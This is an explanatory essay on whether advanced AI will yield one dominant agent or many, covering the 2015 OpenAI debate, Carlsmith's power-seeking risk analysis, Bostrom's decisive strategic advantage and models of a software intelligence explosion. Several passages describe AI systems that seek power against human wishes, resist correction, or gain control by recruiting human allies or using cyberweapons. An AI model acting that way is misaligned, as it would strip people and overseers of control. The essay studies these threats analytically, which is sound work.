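# Open-source and safety-focused AI development: will there be one dominant agent or many?

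## What do the two sides assume about future AI agents?

Open-source artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that its developers publish so that other people can run, study and change it without asking permission. Safety-focused development gives priority to preventing severe harm from AI, whether because people misuse a system or because nobody can control it. Many of its supporters would withhold the most capable systems, and some of the research behind them, from the public. The two aims are compatible for most software and most AI models. The two sides disagree about the most powerful systems, and much of their disagreement depends on what they predict about agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task through their own sequence of actions. One forecast is that a single agent, or the group that controls it, will come to dominate all the others. Another is that many agents of similar strength,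 controlled by many different people, will prevent each other from dominating.

### The exchange of December 2015

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit research company. Musk and Altman, its co-chairs, explained their thinking in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Within a week, the blogger Scott Alexander published a reply, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which reprinted the central part of the interview.

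Musk told Levy that one school of thought favoured many AIs and another a small number, and that "probably many is good". He also thought it would be good to tie AI to the will of individual people. Levy asked whether this might empower Dr Evil, and Musk said the founders had debated that quite a bit. Altman replied that people are safe from Dr Evil because most people are good and can act together, and that "many, many AIs" would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He worried about one system vastly more powerful than any other, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr Evil got hold of it. He expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, and still wanted everyone to have it.

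The founders expressed the same view in private messages as they did to the press. In *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of correspondence released through a later lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts, Altman wrote in June 2015 that the "distributed version of the future" seemed the safest. Musk complained in February 2016 that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". According to Greenspun (2023), *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, the founders had compared a few systems controlled by big corporations with many independent ones over dinner, and had preferred many because of the checks and balances.

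Greg Brockman, another founder, gave the most careful version in March 2016, in a draft answer to a magazine's fact-checker. He wrote that many agents with "about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check, though he would not claim that OpenAI had all the answers. The argument works only if most people who hold AI mean well, their systems are strong enough relative to a hostile one to restrain it before the damage is irreversible, and each owner can make the system do what the owner wants. In the interview, Musk and Altman emphasized the majority's good will and took the owner's control for granted, and Alexander attacked them for this.

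### Dr Good and Dr Amoral

Alexander opens with a fable. Some far-sighted people in 1920 worry that the first country to build an atomic bomb will rule the world, and that one country might corner the scarce supply of uranium. They therefore pay for the invention of a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can assemble from the parts of a Model T engine, and they post the instructions to every household. This prevents a monopoly, but a mistake in assembly usually causes an explosion that destroys a hemisphere. Within a week, ordinary people have destroyed both hemispheres through small errors.

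He then drops Dr Evil from the discussion. To ask who will use a superhuman AI is to suppose that somebody can use it, and he thinks that any usable degree of control over the first one would already be better luck than people have a right to expect. He puts two other characters in Dr Evil's place. Dr Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, and will test for as long as it takes. Dr Amoral does not worry about this and wants to finish first. The argument then runs:

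1. Building an AI without checking its behaviour takes less time than building one and testing it for years.
2. In an even race, then, Dr Amoral wins.
3. Dr Good can win only an uneven race, for instance because the ablest researchers see the danger and join his team.
4. If Dr Good publishes his results while he is still testing, Dr Amoral can copy them and start the system at once.
5. Under full openness, therefore, the most careless developer in the world decides when each new design goes into operation.

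Step 5 is a catastrophe only if two further premises hold, both of which Alexander names. The first is a hard takeoff. *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far above it; it is *hard* if it takes days to months and *slow* if it takes years or decades. Alexander's example starts below human level, with a program as clever as a cow on 1 January that by 1 February has proved a famous mathematical conjecture and begun building a ring around the sun. The second premise is that AI is difficult to control. Programs seldom do what their programmers intended at the first attempt, and even after years of correction by excellent engineers, Google Maps still occasionally suggested a route over a cliff. Google can correct its maps, but an AI more capable than its makers might resist correction. The premises also reinforce each other, because if a weak AI becomes strong quickly, its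 good behaviour while weak is poor evidence of how it will behave once strong.

The argument about Dr Good and Dr Amoral assumes both that takeoff is hard and that control is difficult. If takeoff is slow, Dr Amoral's copy starts out only a little stronger than the world's other systems, people can notice its failures while they can still correct them, and Dr Good has time to finish his tests. Alexander accepts that a slow takeoff would probably lead to many roughly equal AIs, and that OpenAI's plan makes most sense in that case. If takeoff is hard but control is easy, Dr Amoral's haste does no special harm, since his system does as he wishes. Alexander still opposes openness in this case, because a malicious person with the published research could become more powerful than every government before any of them reacted. This is the danger in Levy's question about Dr Evil, and it doesn't depend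 on the race between the two doctors. Alexander hardly discusses the combination of slow takeoff and difficult control, which later writers on safety have spent much of their effort on.

The fable is weaker than the argument that follows it because it assumes that the device's ordinary failure kills everyone, which is the point in dispute. Alexander also quickly dismisses the fear that motivated the founders. He compares a dominant AI company to Microsoft at its most dominant, expects governments to break up or regulate any firm that grows too strong, and concludes that even corporate rule would not be nearly as bad as extinction. He doesn't estimate the probability of either outcome. A reader who thought extinction very unlikely and corporate or state tyranny quite likely could accept all five steps of the argument and still agree with the founders.

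Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI and its leading scientist, largely agreed with the essay. On 2 January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the published record sent Musk a link to it and asked for counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. In his reply, published in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, Sutskever accurately restated the argument that if takeoff is hard and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He did not dispute it. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that OpenAI need not share the science. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy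 in the short and perhaps the medium term because it helped recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

OpenAI (2024), in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, quoted the email to defend itself after Musk sued, but the passage quoted in the body of the post omits both the hard takeoff and the remark about recruitment. One private email is weak evidence of what an organisation believed, but Brockman's draft answer of March 2016, which he meant for publication, makes the same distinction. It says that OpenAI might one day withhold a dangerous technology but would always give away the benefits. So within four months of the founding, "open" could already mean either giving everybody the means to build and change AI or letting everybody use AI that somebody else keeps.

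### Open, closed, unipolar, multipolar

In 2015 the argument was about sharing research papers and source code, and anyone who wanted to act on them still needed a supercomputer. Now it is mostly about sharing weights, the numerical parameters that a model learns in training and that determine its outputs. A model has *open weights* if its developer publishes these parameters, so that anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify the model without paying to train it. A *closed model* is available only through its developer's service, where the developer can monitor use and restrict or withdraw access.

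In the strict sense, an *open-source* AI system must come with more than its weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for ordinary software, requires the parameters (weights), the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers who cannot share some of the data can provide a full description of it instead. Few people in the debate use the term this strictly. For example, 25 companies and groups published a letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" in July 2026, as Ergocun (2026) reports in *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*, but AsiaOne described the signatories as supporting "open-source" models in *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026).

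The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall all the copies of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. For safety, this is the important difference between open-weight and closed models. The host of a closed model can also repair it for every user at once, while the developer of an open one can only offer an update that users may not install.

In a *unipolar* outcome, one AI system, or one group controlling it, holds more power than all others together. In a *multipolar* outcome, several systems or their controllers hold comparable power. *What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), defines a stronger term, *singleton*, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can control the major features of its territory, such as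 taxation.

A singleton could be a machine or a tyranny, but Bostrom also counts a democratic world republic, or a moral code that everyone adopts and enforces. It could contain an enormous number of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does. Every singleton can solve problems of global coordination, such as arms races. If one state among many goes bad, its people can leave, its neighbours can intervene and better-run states can overtake it. None of this would be possible with a bad singleton, because nobody would be outside it. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

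### What "many agents" can mean

"One agent or many" conflates the number of distinct models, the number of running copies, and the number of independent people or organisations that control those copies. These numbers can vary separately; for example, a single model could have a million copies running.

In one version, a firm runs all the copies in its own data centres. A million agents pursue separate tasks, but the firm can change their instructions or switch them all off with one decision. If the firm directs them to a common end, or loses control of them and they cooperate, they amount to one very large actor, so their number alone doesn't make this world multipolar.

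In the other version, the firm has published the weights, and a million owners each run one copy. The model and the number of copies are the same, but power is now widely spread, and no single decision can stop all the copies. Owners will also modify their copies. Analyses cited in the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found numerous open-weight models that people had fine-tuned, meaning trained further on selected examples, to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. The owners will have different purposes, but their copies will not be independent designs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws. A weakness that lets an attacker manipulate one copy will therefore probably let the attacker manipulate most of the others. Sharing an origin also makes the copies less suited to catching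 each other's mistakes.

Most AI use today falls between the two versions. A closed model may serve a million customers, each directing some copies for an hour or a day, while the developer can still overrule any of them. This arrangement fits Sutskever's reading of "open", in which many people benefit from AI but one party controls it. Musk's phrase about individual human will seems to require that each of those customers own the AI they use.

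In the 2015 exchange, the founders thought each additional well-meaning controller of AI could help to restrain a bad one, whereas Alexander saw each additional controller as another chance for something to go wrong. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a long analysis by Joseph Carlsmith, written at the funder Open Philanthropy, develops the second view. Carlsmith argues that as more actors become able to build strategically capable AI, their caution, beliefs and incentives will vary, and some probably won't be careful even if many are. If each of *n* controllers independently has a probability *p* of deploying a system that seeks power against human wishes, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To illustrate with invented numbers, if *p* is one in a thousand, this probability is about 1 per cent with ten controllers and about 63 per cent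 with a thousand.

The formula assumes that controllers' failures are independent, but owners of the same weights would share any dangerous tendency in them, so either almost all of them would have the problem or almost none would. It also measures the chance of at least one failure, which may be small enough for the other controllers to contain. Carlsmith adds that many industries, including pharmaceuticals, have many competitors without a collapse in safety standards, possibly because regulation, liability and the market maintain those standards. Adding controllers therefore raises the chance of an accident but may also raise the chance that somebody stops it. Which effect is larger depends on facts about AI that the formula leaves out.

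### Six assumptions

Most of those facts fall under six headings. The table gives the position that each side typically takes.

| Assumption | Advocates of openness typically hold | Safety-focused critics typically hold |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the lead | Leading developers stay close together, and no system outclasses all the rest | One system or group may get so far ahead that nobody can restrain it |
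| Speed of diffusion | Capabilities spread fast whatever any one developer decides, so secrecy buys little | Even a delay of months is useful for testing and defence, and publication gives it away |
| Mutual checking | Many agents with well-meaning owners will contain the few bad ones | Agents may share flaws, cooperate against people, or react too late |
| Offence-defence balance | Wide access helps defenders find and repair weaknesses faster than attackers exploit them | In some fields one attacker can do more damage than many defenders can prevent |
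| Effect on the race | Sharing lowers the prize for coming first and lets outsiders do safety research | Sharing helps careless developers catch up and leaves careful ones less time |
| Danger of concentrated power | Control by a few firms or governments is among the worst outcomes | It is a real danger, but a smaller or more reversible one than loss of human control |

The assumptions in these rows affect one another. If the leader is far enough ahead, other people's agents cannot check the leader's, so it hardly matters whether those people mean well. Fast diffusion keeps the lead small, which supports the founders' argument, but it also gives careless people strong systems, which supports Alexander's. The balance between attack and defence can outweigh all of this. Someone who expects a slow takeoff, close competition and well-behaved models might still oppose publishing a particular model,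 believing that one malicious user in a million could do damage that the rest could not repair.

Few people accept all of one side's assumptions. In *Clopen AI*, written eight months after OpenAI's launch, the safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) observed that the safety community itself disagreed about openness. She thought the fear of one company choosing a general AI's values was as justified as the fear of publishing such an AI, and that complete secrecy was as bad as complete openness. She proposed deciding separately for each part of an AI whether to publish it. A developer might publish the code that defines the AI's goals, so that outsiders could compare them with society's values, and withhold the code that makes the AI good at achieving them.

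*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that open-weight models decentralise power and make safety research possible. It says that releasing the weights of some models might enable acute misuse, even with safeguards, while withholding the weights of others might concentrate a great deal of power. Here safety researchers share the worry the founders had in 2015. The post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”* warns about the dangers of open models but also counts open-source software among humanity's most valuable public goods. It criticises safety researchers for writing detailed scenarios of the next few years that leave out openly available models. Such scenarios assume from the start that advanced AI will not spread widely.

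Signatories of the July 2026 letter on the open side, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, also acknowledged that open weights carry distinct risks, but argued that prohibition is the wrong response, Ergocun reports. They said that relying solely on closed models creates single points of failure. They added, in a passage AsiaOne quotes, that outsiders may be unable to detect a closed model's failures. Some of these companies have money at stake. Nvidia publishes its own open models, and Microsoft's chief executive has recommended open models to customers as a way to control costs. More than 200 startups, which have a different interest, also opposed restrictions that week. They warned the American government that restricting access to foreign models could hand the largest AI companies a monopoly, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight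 AI*.

### Risk without a single dominant AI

A popular description of the dispute is unfair to both sides. In it, safety researchers fear one rogue machine, and open-source advocates trust in many friendly ones.

Carlsmith writes about *misaligned* AI, meaning systems that pursue objectives their designers did not intend, and in particular those that seek power as a means to those objectives. He notes that much of the earlier writing assumed the threat was a single agent that comes to dominate the world. He thinks the danger is broader, because humans as a whole could permanently lose power "at the hands of one AI system, or many". He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have no control over their fate even though humans constantly compete with each other and no single person or institution rules the earth. Similarly, many misaligned systems of comparable strength could compete,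 bargain and occasionally fight among themselves while people had no part in the result.

He argues that two conditions would bring this about. The first is that nearly all of the most capable systems seek power in ways nobody intended, for instance because no developer has found a reliable and affordable way to prevent it. The second is that those systems drive most of the world's scientific, technological and economic growth. If both hold, he considers the human position "tenuous", however fast takeoff is. He separates five ideas that writers often merge under the word "takeoff": a fast transition, a break with earlier trends, a large lead for one actor, an explosive feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and a single system improving itself. He says that serious risk requires none of them.

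Carlsmith's argument depends on Alexander's premise that AI will be difficult to control, but not on his premise that takeoff will be fast, so it covers the slow-takeoff case that Alexander passed over. If Carlsmith is right, wide release could be unsafe even if no one pulls ahead, because AI agents may balance one another while people hold no power. Brockman's condition of roughly equal capabilities would not protect people in that case, even though it would be met.

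Carlsmith's argument gives only limited support to closed development. If nobody knows how to align capable systems, three careful firms with closed models have the same problem, and his point about the number of actors implies only that they might run into it later or less often. He also gives reasons for hope that resemble Altman's. A world with powerful AI would probably have much better means of detecting and resisting bad behaviour, including AI systems that people had managed to keep aligned, and misaligned systems might have to contend with each other. In April 2021 he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe of this sort by 2070 at about 5 per cent, which he called highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. Both figures are his personal judgements and are not based on measurement.

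The other half of the popular version assumes that open-source advocates have thought about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly everything, and expect to balance one against another. Altman did think that in 2015, but others on the open side doubt that the situation will arise. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company later released the weights of its Llama models, said in 2016 that unless people really messed something up, the machines would always be subservient and never "superhuman", and that talk of a huge danger was far-fetched compared with disease and violence, according to a reporter's message in the *OpenAI Email Archives*. A comment from 2016 is poor evidence of what he or anyone else believes after ten years of rapid progress. The letter of July 2026 is better evidence of the current case for openness. The arguments that Ergocun reports from it concern price,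 competition, dependence on one supplier and scrutiny by outside researchers, and all of them would still apply if no AI system ever surpassed its makers. An objection that assumes a hard takeoff does not answer these arguments unless it comes with a reason to expect one.

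## Could one AI system pull far ahead of all the others?

People who expect a hard takeoff have to explain how one project could improve faster than the rest of the world combined, and they usually argue that AI will take over AI research. A developer whose systems designed their own successors would depend much less on human researchers, and each improvement would speed up the next. If this happened at one company first, a lead of a few months might grow until nobody else could catch up.

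### Decisive strategic advantage

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the standard term for such a lead, a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A project could have this advantage without using it. If it used the advantage to rule the world, the result would be a singleton. According to Katja Grace's chapter summary, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Bostrom thought a superintelligent machine would be more likely to do this than a group of people with the same advantage.

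The leading project's advantage depends on the gap between it and the next one. In the historical cases Bostrom looked at, the leader was ahead by a few months to a few years. If takeoff lasts decades, a gap of that size leaves several projects at much the same level, but if it lasts weeks, the first project may finish before the second has started. Bostrom adds that even if the second project starts its takeoff before the first finishes, it could still lose, because when progress is accelerating, a project slightly behind in time can be far behind in ability. He says the gap also depends on other factors, including how easily ideas spread and whether governments regulate the leader or confiscate its gains.

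Bostrom thought a successful AI project might be quite small. If most of the necessary insights were already public, a small team could combine them and add whatever was missing. Open research, which OpenAI's founders saw as a protection against domination, would then have helped an obscure group to dominate. Such a project is harder to imagine now that frontier models need so much hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

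### The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

The idea of runaway improvement is much older than Bostrom's book. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and writer, defended a version of this idea in a long public debate with the economist Robin Hanson.

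Yudkowsky expected one project's AI to become good enough at designing AI to improve itself. People who improve a tool still have the same brains when they make the next improvement, whereas an AI that improves its own design becomes better able to make the next one. Because this could happen inside one project, that project might pull far ahead of everyone else without needing much outside help.

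Hanson replied that progress comes from many small innovations, which people in different places make and then trade or copy. A project that relied only on its own discoveries would have to match everything the others were finding and sharing. Hanson had spent nine years as an AI researcher, and in a passage Grace quotes, he wrote that he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference" compared with other reasonable choices, and that getting a lot of detail right mattered far more. The disagreement is partly about whether any single discovery in AI could have a very large effect. If none could, a project could not leap ahead by making one discovery first.

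Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, quantified the sceptical case in a guest contribution to Grace's post. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a developer that spent a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold increase, so his objection is weaker for a very large company than for the small team he described.

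Measurements of software progress since the debate give each side some support. Some individual ideas have had large effects. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, cites an analysis of techniques that developers apply after a model's main training. In particular domains, a single technique often improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase. The overall trend has been smoother, as Hanson would expect. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But people did the research in those years, and Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens after AI systems take it over.

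### A model of the feedback loop

Forethought asks what would happen if AI systems could do every task in AI research while the stock of computer chips stayed the same. Progress would then have to come from software, which includes training methods, model design, data and programs that help a model use tools. A *software intelligence explosion* would occur if software improvements alone kept speeding up progress.

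*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, through software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop could most easily favour one company, because a developer can improve its software in private, while better chips usually come from suppliers that have other customers, and new factories take time to build. Holding the chips fixed isolates the software loop and makes the question simpler.

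Two forces determine the result. Software improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and better software increases the amount of research that AI can do. Let *r* be the number of times software capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which is all the work that anyone has put in so far. The time that successive doublings take then follows in three steps:

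1. To double software capability again, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>. Each doubling therefore requires 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much new work as the last.
2. When AI does the research on fixed chips, each doubling of software also doubles the research workforce. The same chips run twice as many AI researchers, or an equivalent improvement in their quality.
3. Time is work divided by workforce, so each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> ÷ 2, or 2<sup>(1/*r*) − 1</sup>, times as long as the last.

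If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and progress accelerates. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the process "fizzles", in Forethought's word. Research can therefore speed up even as it gets harder, provided the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

Suppose the first doubling takes four months. At *r* = 1.25, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit within about 31 months. Infinite capability is impossible, so the model must break down before then, and Forethought expects *r* to fall towards zero as software approaches physical limits. At *r* = 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the one before, so only about five doublings would fit within the same period.

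The model also illustrates Bostrom's point about being slightly behind. In this example, a second project with the same chips and the same *r* starts three months after the first and copies nothing from it. When it starts, the leader is about 1.7 times as capable. The table shows how large the leader's advantage is once it has doubled its software ten times, an improvement of about a thousandfold.

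| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for the leader's first ten doublings | Leader's advantage at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 98 months | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 1 | 40 months | 1.7 times |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 23 months | 5 times |

At *r* = 1.25, the leader has about a hundredfold advantage after twenty doublings, around month 29, even though the second project is still only three months behind. At *r* = 0.8, the same delay matters less over time. A modest lead can therefore become very large without any secret breakthrough. This result depends on the follower copying nothing, an assumption Hanson would reject.

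Even a fizzle could bring large improvements in software. Forethought points out that training a frontier model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. In 2025, the hardware needed to train such a model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies afterwards, and Forethought expected this to become many millions within a few years. Using them for research might cut the doubling time of software from about six months to a month or two, even without further acceleration. If the first doubling took one month and *r* were 0.7, progress would slow from the beginning, but software would still improve about thirtyfold in under a year. A company that reached full automation several months before its competitors could improve its software a lot in that time.

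### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* while people still do the work, by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. Forethought collected these estimates, most of them from Epoch:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for Boolean satisfiability, a type of logic problem | 3.5 |
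| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Forethought considers the computer vision figure the most relevant of Epoch's, but its 5th-to-95th-percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, so the data are compatible with either a fizzle or an explosion. The last figure is the roughest. It comes from dividing a median efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which are a loose proxy for research effort.

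Forethought then adjusts these estimates because they mostly measure the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, whereas software research also gives models new abilities. Gains from training methods also multiply with gains from later improvements. Each of these might raise *r* by up to a factor of two, which takes the best guess to between 1 and 4. However, researchers in these fields also had more computing power every year, which may account for some of the progress credited to their effort. Adjusting for this lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2.

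That final range includes values above and below the threshold, and the adjustments behind it are judgements. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts to a lack of strong evidence, and says that the existing empirical work relies on flawed data and models. For example, the number of researchers in a field is easy to count but doesn't measure how good they are. These data don't justify confidence that *r* is above 1 or that it is below 1.

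### Experiments and training time

The most direct objection to the model is that research needs experiments as well as researchers. A million AI researchers might have to wait for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research computation for final training runs, and the other 90 per cent for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If more thinking cannot replace those experiments, extra AI researchers soon add little. Whitfill and Wu, whom they also cite, tried to measure how far researchers and computation can replace each other, but their findings were inconclusive.

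Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs. If an improvement halves the computation needed to train a model of a given quality, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of that quality. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. Abundant AI labour could catch mistakes before an experiment starts and stop it once the result is clear.

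These replies are plausible for much of the work, but they don't show that small experiments are enough. Forethought acknowledges the further problem that past researchers may have found many easy improvements because growing computing power kept letting them work at new scales. On fixed hardware, AI researchers would have to keep searching at the same scale, where returns might diminish much faster than the historical figures suggest.

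Training time is another limit, since a frontier model's main training run can take months. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. With a thirtyfold gain, for instance, they could cut a run from two months to about three weeks and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. That follows only if the gains continue and developers can spare part of them for speed.

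If computation is the main bottleneck, a rival with more chips could overtake a company that has better automated researchers, which would make a lasting lead in software less likely. But a company that could buy more chips than anyone else might stay ahead for as long as its money lasted, even without a software explosion.

### Evidence from 2026

Most of the published evidence concerns the period before full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain its own acceleration, meaning that capabilities would progress faster and faster without any growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product must be more than 1:

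- **The return to research.** This plays the same role as *r*. They set it at 1, because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the percentage by which research productivity rises when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common scale for comparing models.
- **The effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability.** They put this at about 6.5, meaning that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 of a point on the index.

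The second quantity must therefore be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. They estimate from AI engineers' reported productivity gains that it has been around 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents. That would put the loop at about 60 per cent of the required strength, although they think it has been getting stronger.

They call the calculation rough, and changing one input can reverse the result. They cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the other inputs unchanged, that would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, and the present 9 per cent would exceed it. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation devoted to running coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research inputs may therefore be growing much faster than threefold, which would reduce the return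 to research and raise the threshold. The conclusion that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable on these figures, but it has little margin for error.

Even a successful loop might be narrow or brief. AI systems may become excellent at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, without making similar progress at work that is harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part limits progress. For example, if the code that runs calculations on a chip is already 50 per cent efficient, research can at most double its efficiency. A company could gain a large advantage during a spurt, then stall at the next bottleneck while the others caught up.

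The companies' own reports show that AI is doing more of the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models "led" under 1 per cent of its AI research and development in February and 26 per cent in August. It used its own models to make these ratings, and leading work under human supervision is different from replacing the researchers. In its system card, the safety and capability document it publishes with a model, Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration.

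The two findings are compatible. If a quarter of the work took no time and the rest went on as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real relation is more complicated, since shares of work are not shares of time, but the example shows why automation can rise rapidly before speed increases much. Other self-reports vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers put their productivity gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, and a figure of roughly 4 times from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. They consider the upward trend clear but the size of the gains hard to interpret.

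If one developer had already begun to pull away, it should have stayed in front for longer and longer. Epoch counted 17 changes of lead on its capabilities index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held first place for about seven weeks. This fits Hanson's picture of many developers making comparable progress better than an early version of Yudkowsky's. Automation is also advancing at more than one company, so several leaders could accelerate together and leave everybody else behind without any one of them becoming dominant.

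The count is weaker evidence about the future, because it covers a period in which people still directed most AI research, and the case for a runaway lead is about what happens after that. The leader on the public index could also be well behind a system that a company kept to itself. A developer whose best system was most valuable as a researcher might use it only internally, partly to stop rivals from stealing it, and sell access to weaker models.

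### From a better model to greater power

A company with by far the best AI might still be unable to dominate anyone, because different people may control the AI's copies, which Grace calls the usual outcome with new technology. Inventors generally earn more by selling an invention than by hoarding it. Grace gives the example of writing, whose inventor could have kept it secret as a means to power but would have been foolish to do so.

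Selling AI systems can also make a company's lead permanent. RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term *decisive economic advantage* for a lead that reinforces itself through capability, real-world use and reinvestment. Better systems bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better systems. A company with this advantage could dominate without a sudden jump in capability. Cunningham and colleagues report that outside investment pays for most of the AI companies' spending, so the loop now depends heavily on investors, who can move their money to a competitor.

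The leader would need much more to dominate by force. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, defines decisive strategic advantage more strictly than Bostrom, as having an effective countermeasure to every move an opponent could make. He argues that slightly better predictions or faster responses would not provide this. The computation needed for many problems grows steeply with their size, so extra computing power improves prediction only slowly. If looking one move further ahead doubled the work, a thousand times as much computing power would add only about ten moves. Developing new physical technology also requires experiments, which can go no faster than the materials react, and an agent spread over many places must wait for signals to travel between them.

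Takahashi concludes that a would-be singleton must either control most of the world's computing resources or improve its own hardware so quickly that its advantage grows exponentially. The exception he allows is that a temporary advantage, perhaps gained by luck, could become permanent if its holder used it to gain resources before the others caught up. The leader would then need to be superior at everything only briefly.

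The resources the leader would need depend on the method. The newsletter post *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium and biological weapons require a laboratory, while cyberweapons need only a computer. It also considers how long someone would need to control a superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage. A rogue employee might have control for a few hours, and the leaders of a military coup for a few days, but neither is likely to be long enough if the plan requires factories. A plan that uses only computers would be quicker, but opponents might disconnect equipment or repair it.

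One reader of Grace's post cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men with better technology defeated states of millions. Others objected that the Spanish had help from epidemics and many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, answered that an AI could find human allies too, for example by advising one side in a war and ending up in charge. His reply makes conquest by a small force more believable, but it also means that superior technology only partly explains the Spanish victories.

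The other case was the American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945. One reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities at once. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Grace added that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that a small group inside it would have found domination much harder. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, applies the idea to states as well. It asserts that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and discusses whether China or the democracies will have it. A state already has an army, territory and the power to tax, while a company with the same model would have to acquire equivalents or persuade a government to act for it.

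Governments could also act against the company. One commenter on Grace's post argued that a project would not need most of the world economy, because it could focus on a small target such as the armed forces, or steal what other people produced. Christiano replied that an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its own assets confiscated than to get away with stealing the world's. He accepted that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in open conflict if it surprised an unprepared world, but he did not expect the world to be that unprepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible.

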